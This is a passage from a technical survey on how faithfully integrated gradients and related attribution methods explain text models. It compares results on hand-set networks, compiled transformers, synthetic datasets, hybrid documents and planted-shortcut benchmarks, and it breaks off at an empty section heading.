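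The two subsequence networks agree on the label of every string, but IG produces very different heat-maps for them. Hao measured the difference with an ablation test, which removes letters in order of their scores until the label changes. Scores are better if a smaller share of the string has to be removed. In "aaab", for example, removing the b first destroys the only target pair with 25% of the string removed, while removing the a's first takes 75%.

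On the counter-based network, IG needed to remove 47.5% of the string, close to the 42.7% needed with the best possible order. On the finite-state network, it needed to remove 94.9%, hardly better than the 96.1% for removing letters at random. IG achieved about 91% of the possible improvement over random removal on the counter-based network and 2% on the finite-state network.

These networks classify every string correctly, including strings with letters missing, so they avoid the usual worry with removal tests, that a network may behave oddly on altered inputs. The test is therefore unlikely to explain the near-random result on the finite-state network.

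Integrated gradients (IG) does not violate implementation invariance when it gives different attributions to networks that label every string the same. The axiom is meant to keep an explanation of behaviour from depending on how a network is wired, but it requires equal attributions only for networks that agree on every possible input. Those inputs include the vectors that lie between those representing letters. Networks that agree on the label of every string can still differ on these vectors and in the size of their scores.

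IG can score functions differently even when they agree on every possible text. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 if a particular letter is present and 0 if it is absent. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ have identical outputs on all four possible inputs, but at (1, 1) IG splits the credit evenly for the first and two to one for the second. For $x_1^{19}x_2$, which also agrees on all four inputs, IG gives the first letter 95% of the credit. The scores differ because they depend entirely on how the functions behave at fractional values, which no text produces.

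This weakens the axiom's appeal for language models in particular. An image can fade gradually to black, so an image model's behaviour along the path has some practical meaning. But two text models can give the same output for every text, and their IG attributions can still differ.

### Saturation and the blank heat-map

Hao also tested how saturation affects the heat-maps. The effect is easy to work out for the counting network because its labels do not depend on $u$. Raising $u$ pushes $\tanh(u)$ towards 1, on the flat part of the curve, but the a's still determine the label whenever they outnumber the b's. The table shows the score of each a in aaabb for several values of $u$. Each b gets the negative of that score. The middle column uses the 100-step sum.

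| $u$ | IG, exact integral | IG, 100 steps | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.0000015 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 0.44 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.00000003 | practically 0 |

Gradient × input vanishes first, and the 100-step sum eventually vanishes too, but the exact integral does not. When $u$ is 1,000, nearly all of the output's change happens before $\alpha$ reaches 0.003, but the sum's first step is at 0.01. All four networks give the same answers, yet one can have a clear heat-map and another a blank one, which would surprise someone who expects identical behaviour to have identical explanations.

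On the stack network, every IG score is zero. To copy brackets cleanly into and out of memory, the network uses very large multipliers, which push $g_t$ to the flat ends of its curve. The gradient has to pass through that function to reach the input, and a slope of zero at any step makes it zero. In the single-precision arithmetic that neural-network software commonly uses, $\tanh(10)$ rounds to exactly 1. The software then calculates the slope as $1 - 1^2 = 0$, which leaves no small nonzero scores to rank.

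This error is more in the computed scores than in the integral. A completeness check would reveal it if the predicted bracket's logit differs between the input and the baseline. Adding steps might not fix it, though, because such extreme multipliers confine the change in output to a very small part of the path.

### Is a hand-set network a fair test?

One objection to these tests is that gradient descent would never produce such weights. It usually finds smoother solutions and spreads a computation over many units, rather than having each unit do one thing. So IG might do badly on a network with hand-set weights and well on any model that people would actually use.

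Hao does not answer this objection directly, but notes that trained LSTMs do learn counters and that a trained network has no known correct explanation to check attributions against. The point about counters helps less than it seems to, because IG did well on the counters. It failed on the finite-state machine and the stack, whose resemblance to trained networks is in doubt.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) make a stronger case for setting weights by hand. They trained an image network on data in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre, so knowing the rule that generated the data was not enough to know which features the network used. They also note that a method's failure on a hand-set network disproves the claim that it works on every network of that type, but a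 success does not prove the claim.

Their own networks count coloured pixels to find the dominant colour in an image. IG failed their test with a black baseline but passed it with the image's true background colour, although the two colours were close (0 and 20 on a scale that runs to 255). They call the setting a sanity check and acknowledge that their model does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test transformers or text. Still, the result suggests that a poor score on a hand-set network may come from how IG was configured. Hao's finite-state result has the same limit, because other baselines or paths might do better.

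Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *XAI-Units*. They ran IG both on networks with hand-set weights and on networks trained to learn the same function. The inputs are short lists of numbers rather than text. The table gives the mean squared error between IG's attributions and the expected ones, so lower is better.

| Behaviour of the network | IG error, hand-set | IG error, trained |
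|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the inputs | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| True only if all inputs are true | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| True if any input is true | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| One input changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.060 |

In four of the five rows, IG was exact to three decimal places on the hand-set networks and less accurate on the trained ones. Some of the extra error may not be due to IG, since a trained network can learn a function slightly different from the intended one.

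Cancellation is the exception, and it fits the objection. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2c)$, setting $c = 1$ cancels the effect of $x = 1$. With a zero baseline, the value inside the ReLU is $-\alpha$, so the output and its gradient stay at 0 along the whole path. IG therefore assigns zero to both inputs, even though removing $c$ would raise the output from 0 to 1. Using more integration steps does not change this, and the completeness check passes because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. This failure is worse than the stack network's blank heat-map, which the check can detect.

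Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks suffer less because they spread the conflict over many neurons, so some gradients remain. This explanation is reasonable, but the trained network also had trouble learning the task, with a prediction error of 0.160, which makes the comparison less clean. The result supports a moderate version of the objection, that hand-set weights can exaggerate a real weakness. The same cancellation can happen in trained networks, since they also contain ReLUs.

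### Transformers compiled from programs

The natural next step after Hao's LSTMs is a transformer whose weights come from a known program. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. One of its example programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are x's, which is similar to Hao's counting task.

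*Tracr* suggests testing gradient-based attribution on compiled transformers in future work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections that could be used for this, one of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 programs with their transformers. But there seems to be no published test of IG's token scores on compiled transformers. The published tests that include IG apply it to connections inside the network.

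Researchers study these connections to find a model's circuit, the set of internal parts that carries out a task. Edge attribution patching is a quick way to search for it. For each connection, the method takes the difference between the signals that two input texts produce and multiplies it by a gradient to estimate how much the output would change if one signal replaced the other. This is close to gradient × input, and it fails in the same way when gradients vanish. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) therefore combines it with IG, adding up gradients along a straight line from one text's embeddings to the other's.

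Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested both versions in *InterpBench*. They trained new transformers to follow the same circuits as Tracr's models, because most of Tracr's own weights are zero and its models use only a small part of their activations. During training, they swapped internal signals between inputs and penalised the model if a part of the circuit did not have the effect that the program predicts, or if a part outside the circuit had any effect on the answer. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model, and the circuit is still known.

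Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 of these models by how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above all the others. ACDC, which tests connections by replacing their signals, did best overall. It beat every other method by a statistically significant margin except the IG version of edge attribution patching, which used only 10 points on the path. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. The researchers found very small gradients in the models, perhaps because they had trained each one until it matched its circuit perfectly.

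That is good evidence that averaging along a path can correct for saturation in a gradient method, in networks more realistic than Hao's. It is weaker evidence about heat-maps over words, because the scores go to internal connections instead of tokens, and both ends of the path are real texts, so the method never needs an artificial baseline such as zero vectors. Finding no significant difference on 16 small models also does not show that the IG version is as good as ACDC.

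*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit-finding methods on larger language models, including one with 8 billion parameters, and on a model with a known circuit. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts of the model to switch off performed best.

Researchers still debate whether compiled programs resemble what training produces. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) abandoned them as a reference for trained models because a compiled program contains whatever its author wrote, which need not match what the trained model does. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues often recovered simple RASP programs from small trained transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data. This makes the procedures in hand-set networks look less artificial, but the weights that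 carry them out can still be very different from trained ones, and IG's results depend on both the procedure and the weights.

The closest test to Hao's for token scores on a modern transformer comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. On the version that responded most reliably, occlusion put all of its attribution on the trigger, while IG put 4% there.

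## Tests on models trained on artificial or assembled text

Setting a network's weights by hand makes its whole computation visible, but such a network may not resemble a trained one. Many researchers instead train or choose a model for text built so that they know which parts should determine the label. If the model labels new examples correctly, they assume it uses those parts and check whether the attributions fall on them. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) calls such a model a "grey box", because researchers know the rule behind the data but do not see how the model applies it.

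One of their own datasets shows how this presumption can be wrong. It contains strings of round and square brackets, some well nested, like "([])", and others that differ from a well-nested string in one bracket. The model is meant to tell them apart by matching each bracket with its partner. But changing a single bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one shape, so a model could reach 100% accuracy by counting each kind of bracket and ignoring their order. It would wrongly accept "([)]", but no such string appears in the data.

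A model could reach perfect accuracy on this dataset by counting brackets, although Jumelet and Zuidema argue that only a model using the grammatical rules could do so. A faithful attribution for a counting model would treat all closing brackets of the same shape alike, so it would be scored as wrong against the answer key. Jumelet and Zuidema's model probably did match the brackets, though its accuracy alone could not show this. A method that replaces two brackets at a time and records the change in output ranked the true partner first essentially every time, whereas a counting model could not tell which closing bracket in "()()" belongs to the first opening one.

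An answer key can list either the tokens that predict the label in the data or the tokens that the model uses. The two lists match if only one cue predicts the label and the model uses only that cue. Faithfulness depends on what the model uses, but most of the tests below start from what predicts the label.

### Rules learned from artificial sequences

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each item in the sequence has two slots. At two random positions, $a$ and $b$, the first slot holds a number to use in the calculation, $n_a$ or $n_b$. Everywhere else the number is in the second slot, and the network has to ignore it. For subtraction, the attributions should be $n_a$ at position $a$, $-n_b$ at position $b$ and zero elsewhere.

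Across 50 networks, gradient × input came close to this. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with the first number and −0.99 with the second, and 98% of its attribution fell on the two positions. Occlusion did well on addition, but on subtraction it put only 25% of its attribution on those positions. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks behaved oddly when one number was missing because every training example had contained two relevant numbers.

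They did not test IG, because two earlier comparisons had found it inferior to methods they were already testing. IG might have passed, since with a zero baseline it gives the same scores as gradient × input for a perfectly linear function such as $n_a - n_b$. But the numbers in the subtraction task were all between 0.5 and 1, so the networks had no training examples like the inputs on the half of IG's path nearer to zero, where every number is below 0.5. If missing numbers distorted occlusion's scores, very small ones could distort IG's, so the study is not evidence for or against IG.

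Jumelet and Zuidema tested Integrated Hessians, an extension of IG that scores pairs of tokens. It applies IG to itself to measure how much one token contributed to another token's IG score. In one of their tasks, a string is correct if its first two symbols are identical, so "aabcb" is correct and "cabcb" is not. Neither symbol predicts the label by itself. Plain IG could give both symbols high scores, but it could not show that they matter because they are equal.

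The table gives the average rank of the correct pair for a small LSTM. An average of 1 means the correct pair always ranked highest, and 0.5 is about chance.

| Baseline for Integrated Hessians | Identical symbols | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.81 | 0.591 |
| Samples of correct strings | 1.00 | 0.723 |
| Samples of corrupted strings | 0.31 | 0.665 |
| Same string with round and square brackets swapped | not tested | 0.837 |

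On the task with identical symbols, Integrated Hessians scored perfectly with one baseline and well below chance with another, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that it consistently failed to find the correct interactions is too strong for that task. On the bracket task, two other methods scored 1.000 with the swapped baseline, so the model's behaviour did contain the information that Integrated Hessians missed.

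The best baseline also changed with the task. Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked each method's results against the grammatical links between words. Zero vectors had been a poor baseline on the brackets, but here they gave some of the best results for other methods. Integrated Hessians scored 0.577 with zero vectors and 0.516 with padding tokens. These low scores are hard to interpret because RoBERTa may not rely much on grammatical links.

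### Labels that nothing predicts

Another approach removes every useful cue. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign, on strings of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixes the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another mixes full stops and commas, and a third puts a fixed set of punctuation marks in random order. As expected, the models did about as well as chance on new strings.

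No word or position predicts the label, so a method that keeps giving its highest score to commas, or to the first token, appears to be biased. Kamp and colleagues recorded the highest-scored token in each of 1,000 test strings over ten training runs. They then measured how unevenly these tokens were spread over positions and over token types, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. The table averages their results over the three datasets.

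| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| IG without multiplying by the input | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| IG multiplied by the input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The version of IG that multiplies by the input is closest to the standard formula. This multiplication increased both kinds of bias for both models on all three datasets. One likely reason for the increase in token-type bias is that a token whose embedding has a larger norm can get a larger score from the same average gradient. It is less clear why the multiplication would favour certain positions.

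A model that scores at chance has no useful cue, but it may still respond more to some token positions than others. If a model trained on random labels bases its output probabilities mainly on the first token, a method that highlights that token is faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the model's bias with the method's, so they also compared the methods with one another on the same models. The method that differed most from the others, most often the plain gradient, was usually also the most biased. This suggests that some of the bias comes from the method, but the plain gradient and IG measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

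A second experiment joined real sentences in groups of three, either all causal or all non-causal, and included every order of each group. Both models scored above 0.98 on this task. If one sentence dominates the model's decision regardless of order, the highest-scored token should fall equally often in the first, middle and last sentence. For BERT on causal texts, IG without the multiplication had the strongest position bias of the six methods, even though it had the lowest or joint lowest bias on all three random datasets.

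### Finding the relevant sentence

Researchers can also assemble documents from ordinary text so that they know which words should score highly. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and had a model classify the resulting "hybrid documents". If the model assigned a hybrid to the electronics newsgroup, for example, the highest-scored word should come from a sentence posted there. This test, called the pointing game, uses only the highest-scored word.

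Their second test used unaltered sentences. A model predicted from the words before a verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. When "encourages" follows "the link provided by the editor above", the subject, "link", should get the highest score, not "editor", although both are singular.

The table shows how often each method pointed to the right place on some of the networks tested. The results are for raw class scores, not probabilities, and IG used a zero baseline and 50 steps. The convolutional network detects short phrases, the GRU is a simpler variant of the LSTM, and LIMSSE is a version of LIME that runs the model on fragments of up to six words.

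| Test and network | IG | Gradient × input | Length of averaged gradient | LIMSSE | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Yelp reviews, LSTM | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Hybrid newsgroup posts, LSTM | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid newsgroup posts, convolutional | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Subject of the verb, LSTM | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Subject of the verb, GRU | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

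Much of the difference between IG and LIMSSE comes from the kind of cue involved. A phrase such as "highly recommend" can reveal a review's sentiment without the rest of the text, so LIMSSE's method of running the model on short fragments works well there. In subject-verb agreement, the subject may be more than six words before its verb, and then no fragment contains both the subject and the end of the text. On this task LIMSSE did about as well as always choosing the word just before the verb, which was right 66% of the time. IG always runs the model on the whole sequence, so it can pick up long-range dependencies. It beat gradient × input on all four networks tested.

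IG helped much less with the LSTM on newsgroup posts. Poerner and colleagues had attributed the poor result of gradient × input there to saturation, which they expected IG to correct. They suggest that 50 steps may have been too few. How each token's vector was reduced to one score mattered more. Using the length of the averaged gradient instead of its dot product with the embedding lowered IG's result on the Yelp LSTM from 0.85 to 0.69, about the level of a random word. When length is used, a word that strongly opposes the predicted class can get the highest score.

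Neither answer key is fully reliable. A positive review may contain a complaint. In "few if any events in history", followed by "are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb will be plural, but the key counts only "events" as correct. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise caution about absolute scores but defend comparisons between methods. Those comparisons are safe only if errors in the key affect all methods equally. If the model relies on "few", the most faithful method is marked wrong for identifying that word.

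Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, applied the idea of hybrid documents to DistilBERT. They joined two or four texts that the model had classified correctly, half of them from the class to be explained and half from others. Their metric takes into account every token and its sign:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{target}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{other}}}$$

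Here $P$ is the total positive attribution, $N$ is the size of the total negative attribution, and the subscripts show whether the texts belong to the target class or to other classes. Each text's attribution is divided by its length. For example, suppose two texts have equal length. The target-class text has a positive total of 4 and a negative total of 1, and the other text has a positive total of 2 and a negative total of 3. The correct part is the positive attribution on the target-class text plus the negative attribution on the other, which is 4 + 3 = 7 out of 10, so the score is 0.7.

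IG scored 0.918 on short film reviews, 0.943 on tweets labelled with one of six emotions, and 0.830 on long film reviews. LIME scored 0.902, 0.845 and 0.852. The other four methods, including gradient × input, scored close to the chance level of 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues also considered how much computation each method needed and rated IG the best of the six overall, although LIME scored higher on the long reviews.

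This is among the most favourable results for IG on text, partly because of the test's design. Sentiment is often close to additive, with some words raising the score for "positive" and others lowering it. IG divides the change in output into signed contributions, and TextFocus measures whether the signs are correct. It does not check which words within a text get the credit, so attributing a good review to "film" scores the same as attributing it to "wonderful".

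The configuration also suited IG. Mariotti and colleagues increased the number of steps until the completeness gap was below 1%. They used the unknown-word token as the baseline because it had given IG the best TextFocus scores, though IG also did well with the other special tokens. Some of the methods compared with IG were weak. For example, the researchers averaged the coordinates of each plain gradient vector instead of using the more meaningful gradient norm. Gradient × input may have suffered from the layer normalisation that DistilBERT applies to its embeddings before anything else.

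Two checks make the result more convincing. IG's average score on short reviews fell from 0.91 to 0.51 when the model was randomly initialised, so its success depends on what the model has learned. A list of positive and negative words compiled without the model would have kept its score. The second check concerns the joined texts, which are unlike the single texts DistilBERT saw in training. When Mariotti and colleagues repeated the same sentence several times in one input, IG ranked its words similarly in each copy.

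### Checking the answer key against the model

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) builds its test from question-answering data. A model receives a question and a passage and decides whether the passage contains the answer. When the model correctly decides that it does, the sentence with the answer should have the highest score. The key covers the whole sentence because the model may use the words around the answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", a model might recognise from "capital of France is" that the question has an answer, without relying on "Paris".

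They also tested whether the models depended on this sentence. For a model based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, removing the sentence lowered the probability of "answerable" by 0.70 on average, while removing everything else lowered it by only 0.04. For a RoBERTa model, the drops were 0.62 and 0.03. This is better evidence about the models than accuracy alone, although removing text can create unusual inputs and averages can hide exceptions.

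On the main dataset, IG found the right sentence for 86% of passages with the ALBERT model and 67% with RoBERTa, when a sentence's score was the sum of its word scores. A random ranking found it for about 25%. LIME reached 70% and 58%, though Rychener and colleagues could run only 100 samples per text instead of the usual 5,000. The plain gradient did better than IG, at 91% and 75%.

This last comparison depended on how the word scores were combined. With sums, the plain gradient did better than IG on both models and all five datasets. With the highest word score in each sentence, IG did better in seven of the ten comparisons, including all five with ALBERT. On the main dataset, IG's result with ALBERT hardly changed, from 86% to 87%, but the gradient's fell from 91% to 81%. The models and the answer key were the same in both cases, so the reversal reflects how the scores were combined more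 than which method is more faithful.

### When the answer key describes only the data

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, made the answer key much more precise by editing individual words. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in a female, a male and a non-binary form. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A model has to identify the form, and because the rest of the sentence stays the same, only the edited words predict the label. In a harder version of the dataset, only the words that refer to the subject change, so the male form ends in "his Aunt".

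Their metric, mass accuracy, rescales the scores to add up to 1 and then sums the scores of the edited words. Suppose the scores in "She loves her cat" are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The edited words are "She" and "her", so the mass accuracy is 0.6. The same scores would get full marks in the pointing game, because "She" has the highest score. Precision@2, the share of the two highest-scored words that were edited, would be 0.5, because "loves" ranks above "her". A method that usually ranks a correct word first but spreads the remaining scores widely can therefore look excellent in one study and mediocre in another that uses a different metric.

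Wilming and colleagues tested several versions of BERT that differed in which layers they had retrained. IG had the highest mass accuracy of the eight attribution methods for every version on both datasets. But on the harder dataset, most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on the edited words.

No method matched a simple baseline that ignores the model and scores each word by its covariance with the label, a measure of how closely the word's presence goes with one form of the sentence. These scores would be the same for every model, including one that had learned nothing, so they cannot faithfully describe any particular model. The baseline does best because the answer key lists words that predict the label, and covariance detects those words. Wilming and colleagues call their standard of correctness "data-centric" and do not expect any method to meet it perfectly.

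A faithful method can lose marks under this standard even if the model is highly accurate. In the harder dataset, "Aunt" appears in all three forms of the example sentence, so it does not help to predict the label. But a model that adds up all the female words would have to discount "Aunt" to find the gender of the subject. Suppose that $x_1 = s + a$ is the total evidence for "female", where $s$ comes from the subject and $a$ from "Aunt", and that $x_2 = a$ is a separate signal for "Aunt". The model can recover the subject's gender by computing

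$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

With a zero baseline, IG gives $x_2$ a score of $-a$. This is correct for the model, because removing $x_2$ would change the output, but any credit for "Aunt" is an error under the key. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label but improves the prediction by cancelling something irrelevant in another feature. Wilming and colleagues suggest suppressor variables as one possible reason attribution methods fell short of the covariance baseline.

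Their other explanation is bias from pre-training. For example, BERT may have learned to associate "kitchen" with women, and that association could still affect its output after fine-tuning without changing many labels. If so, a faithful attribution should give "kitchen" some credit. Retraining or fine-tuning the embeddings brought the attributions closer to the key, which fits this explanation.

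Nearly all methods did much better on a small attention model trained from scratch on the edited sentences alone, and gradient × input came first, almost level with the covariance baseline. This could mean that some of IG's apparent errors on BERT are correct reports of associations BERT learned in pretraining. But the small model also has only one attention layer, and a simpler computation may be easier for any gradient method to explain. The comparison therefore cannot separate such correct reports from errors that IG makes on a deep network.

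## Tests with shortcuts planted in real datasets

We can be more confident about which tokens a model relies on if no other tokens predict the label. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting shortcuts, simple cues that a model can use instead of doing the task properly, in three real datasets. They were motivated by a practical problem, that sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews can learn that a phrase like "3 out of 10" settles the label and then largely ignore the rest of the review. A developer checking for this needs an attribution method that ranks those tokens highest.

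The protocol has six steps.

1. Choose a type of shortcut that the attribution method should be able to find, and the tokens that will form it.
2. Sample texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens, and label each text by the shortcut's rule, whatever the text says. Add these texts to the original training data. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a second model of the same architecture on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
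4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens of the shortcut test set with each attribution method.
6. Compare the highest-scored tokens with the shortcut tokens.

The added texts made each training set 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues did not tune this figure. They wanted enough examples for the model to learn the shortcut, but not so many that it would do worse on the original task.

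### Three shortcuts

- **Single token.** One of two special tokens appears in the text, and which one it is determines the label.
- **Token in context.** One of two indicator tokens determines the label, but only if a third special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Two special tokens both appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

In Bastings and colleagues' example of the ordered pair, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labelled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". The reverse order would make the label positive.

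These tokens are new to the model's vocabulary, so no real review can contradict the rule. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label. For instance, "a charming and zeroa fun movie" is still labelled positive. A model that relied on one token alone would therefore make mistakes in training. These examples also make the model less likely to treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

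### Checking that the model uses the shortcut

On the test sets where every text contains a shortcut, the LSTMs reached at least 99.8% accuracy and the BERT models at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the ordinary words in these texts don't help predict the labels. Learning the shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original task by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar attribution results.

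The two checks are more convincing for the single-token shortcut than for the shortcuts that use two tokens. Both tokens are always present in the ordered-pair test set, so a model could get every label right by reading the first special token and ignoring the second. Similarly, a model could solve the token-in-context test set using the indicator token alone. The training texts with only one special token discourage both strategies, but accuracy on the shortcut test set can't rule them out. If a model ignored one of the two tokens, a faithful method would rank only the other at the top and lose half its score.

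The attributions give some evidence that the key is correct. On BERT, gradient norm ranked both tokens at the top in nearly every text for most datasets, which would be unlikely if the model used only one of them. The key is less certain for the LSTM on long film reviews with the token-in-context shortcut, where no method found more than 73% of the tokens.

### Precision@k and mean rank

Let $G(x)$ be the set of $k$ shortcut tokens in a text $x$, $\mathrm{top}_r(x)$ the $r$ highest-scored tokens, and $D$ the test set. Then

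$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min\{r : G(x)\subseteq \mathrm{top}_r(x)\}$$

Precision@k is the share of the top $k$ tokens that are shortcut tokens. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. The best possible mean rank is 1 for the single token and 2 for the pairs.

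Take the invented sentence "the zeroa plot is thin but onea charming", which an ordered-pair model labels negative. Suppose a method gives these scores for the negative label:

| zeroa | thin | onea | but | plot | is | the | charming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The top two tokens are "zeroa" and "thin". Only "zeroa" belongs to the shortcut, so precision@2 is 0.5. Both shortcut tokens are among the top three, so the rank is 3. If "onea" had scored −0.30 and come last, precision would still be 0.5, but the rank would be 8.

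### Results on LSTMs and BERT

Bastings and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM and BERT-base on three datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average. IMDB contains film reviews about ten times that length. Toxicity contains comments by Wikipedia editors, 9% of them toxic.

Each cell in the table gives precision on SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, in that order. The integrated gradients (IG) results use logits and 100 steps, and LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token in 3,000 altered copies of each text.

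| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IG from zero vectors | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 |
| LSTM, IG from unknown-word token | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
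| LSTM, LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |
| BERT, IG from zero vectors | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, IG from mask token | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, IG from padding token | 0.79, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.14, 0.27, 0.18 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
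| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |

On the LSTM, IG found single-token shortcuts almost perfectly and did reasonably well on pairs, where a random ranking would score 0.10 or less. But IG, which averages gradients along a path, did not consistently outperform gradient × input. With zero vectors as the baseline, IG's precision was higher on three of the six two-token tests and lower on the other three.

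Gradient norm scored close to 0.5 on every LSTM pair. It seems to have found one token but usually missed the other. On SST2's ordered pairs, where sentences have about 20 tokens, a reader had to go through 15 to find both.

On BERT the order reverses. Gradient norm was nearly perfect. Both it and LIME beat IG on eight of the nine tests and tied on the other, even though IG used its best overall baseline, the mask token. The gap looks even larger in the mean ranks. On IMDB's ordered pairs, IG had a precision of 0.61, but a reader had to go through 82 tokens on average to find both parts of the shortcut, compared with 2 for gradient norm.

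Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy than an LSTM's, but the experiment did not test this.

### What changed IG's results

The choice of baseline mattered most on BERT. Using the mask token instead of zero vectors raised precision from 0.59 to 0.99 for single tokens in IMDB and from 0.31 to 0.71 for ordered pairs in SST2. This change made no difference on two of the nine tests. The padding token gave IG its best result for single tokens in SST2 but some of its worst results elsewhere.

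With zero vectors as the baseline, IG's precision on BERT matched that of gradient × input to two decimal places on all nine tests. This is expected from the failure caused by layer normalisation, because each step on the path then gives nearly the same scores as gradient × input, multiplied by a constant. The match therefore reflects this configuration and is no evidence that averaging along a path is useless in general. On the LSTM, the two methods gave clearly different results.

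Using probabilities instead of logits lowered IG's precision on all nine BERT tests with the mask baseline, for example from 0.71 to 0.48 for single tokens in SST2. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps barely changed most results. The main exceptions were token-in-context shortcuts with probabilities and the mask baseline, where precision rose from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB. Even with these gains, IG did no better than with logits and 100 steps. Narrow gradient spikes, like those Makino and colleagues described, could explain why more steps helped.

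IG may be able to do better on BERT than it did with the mask token as its baseline. LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning, the training on the classification task, included unknown-word tokens but no masks. The same reasoning could apply to IG, but they tried the unknown-word baseline only on the LSTM. Mariotti and colleagues found it the best baseline for IG on DistilBERT.

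### The 12 to 13% result

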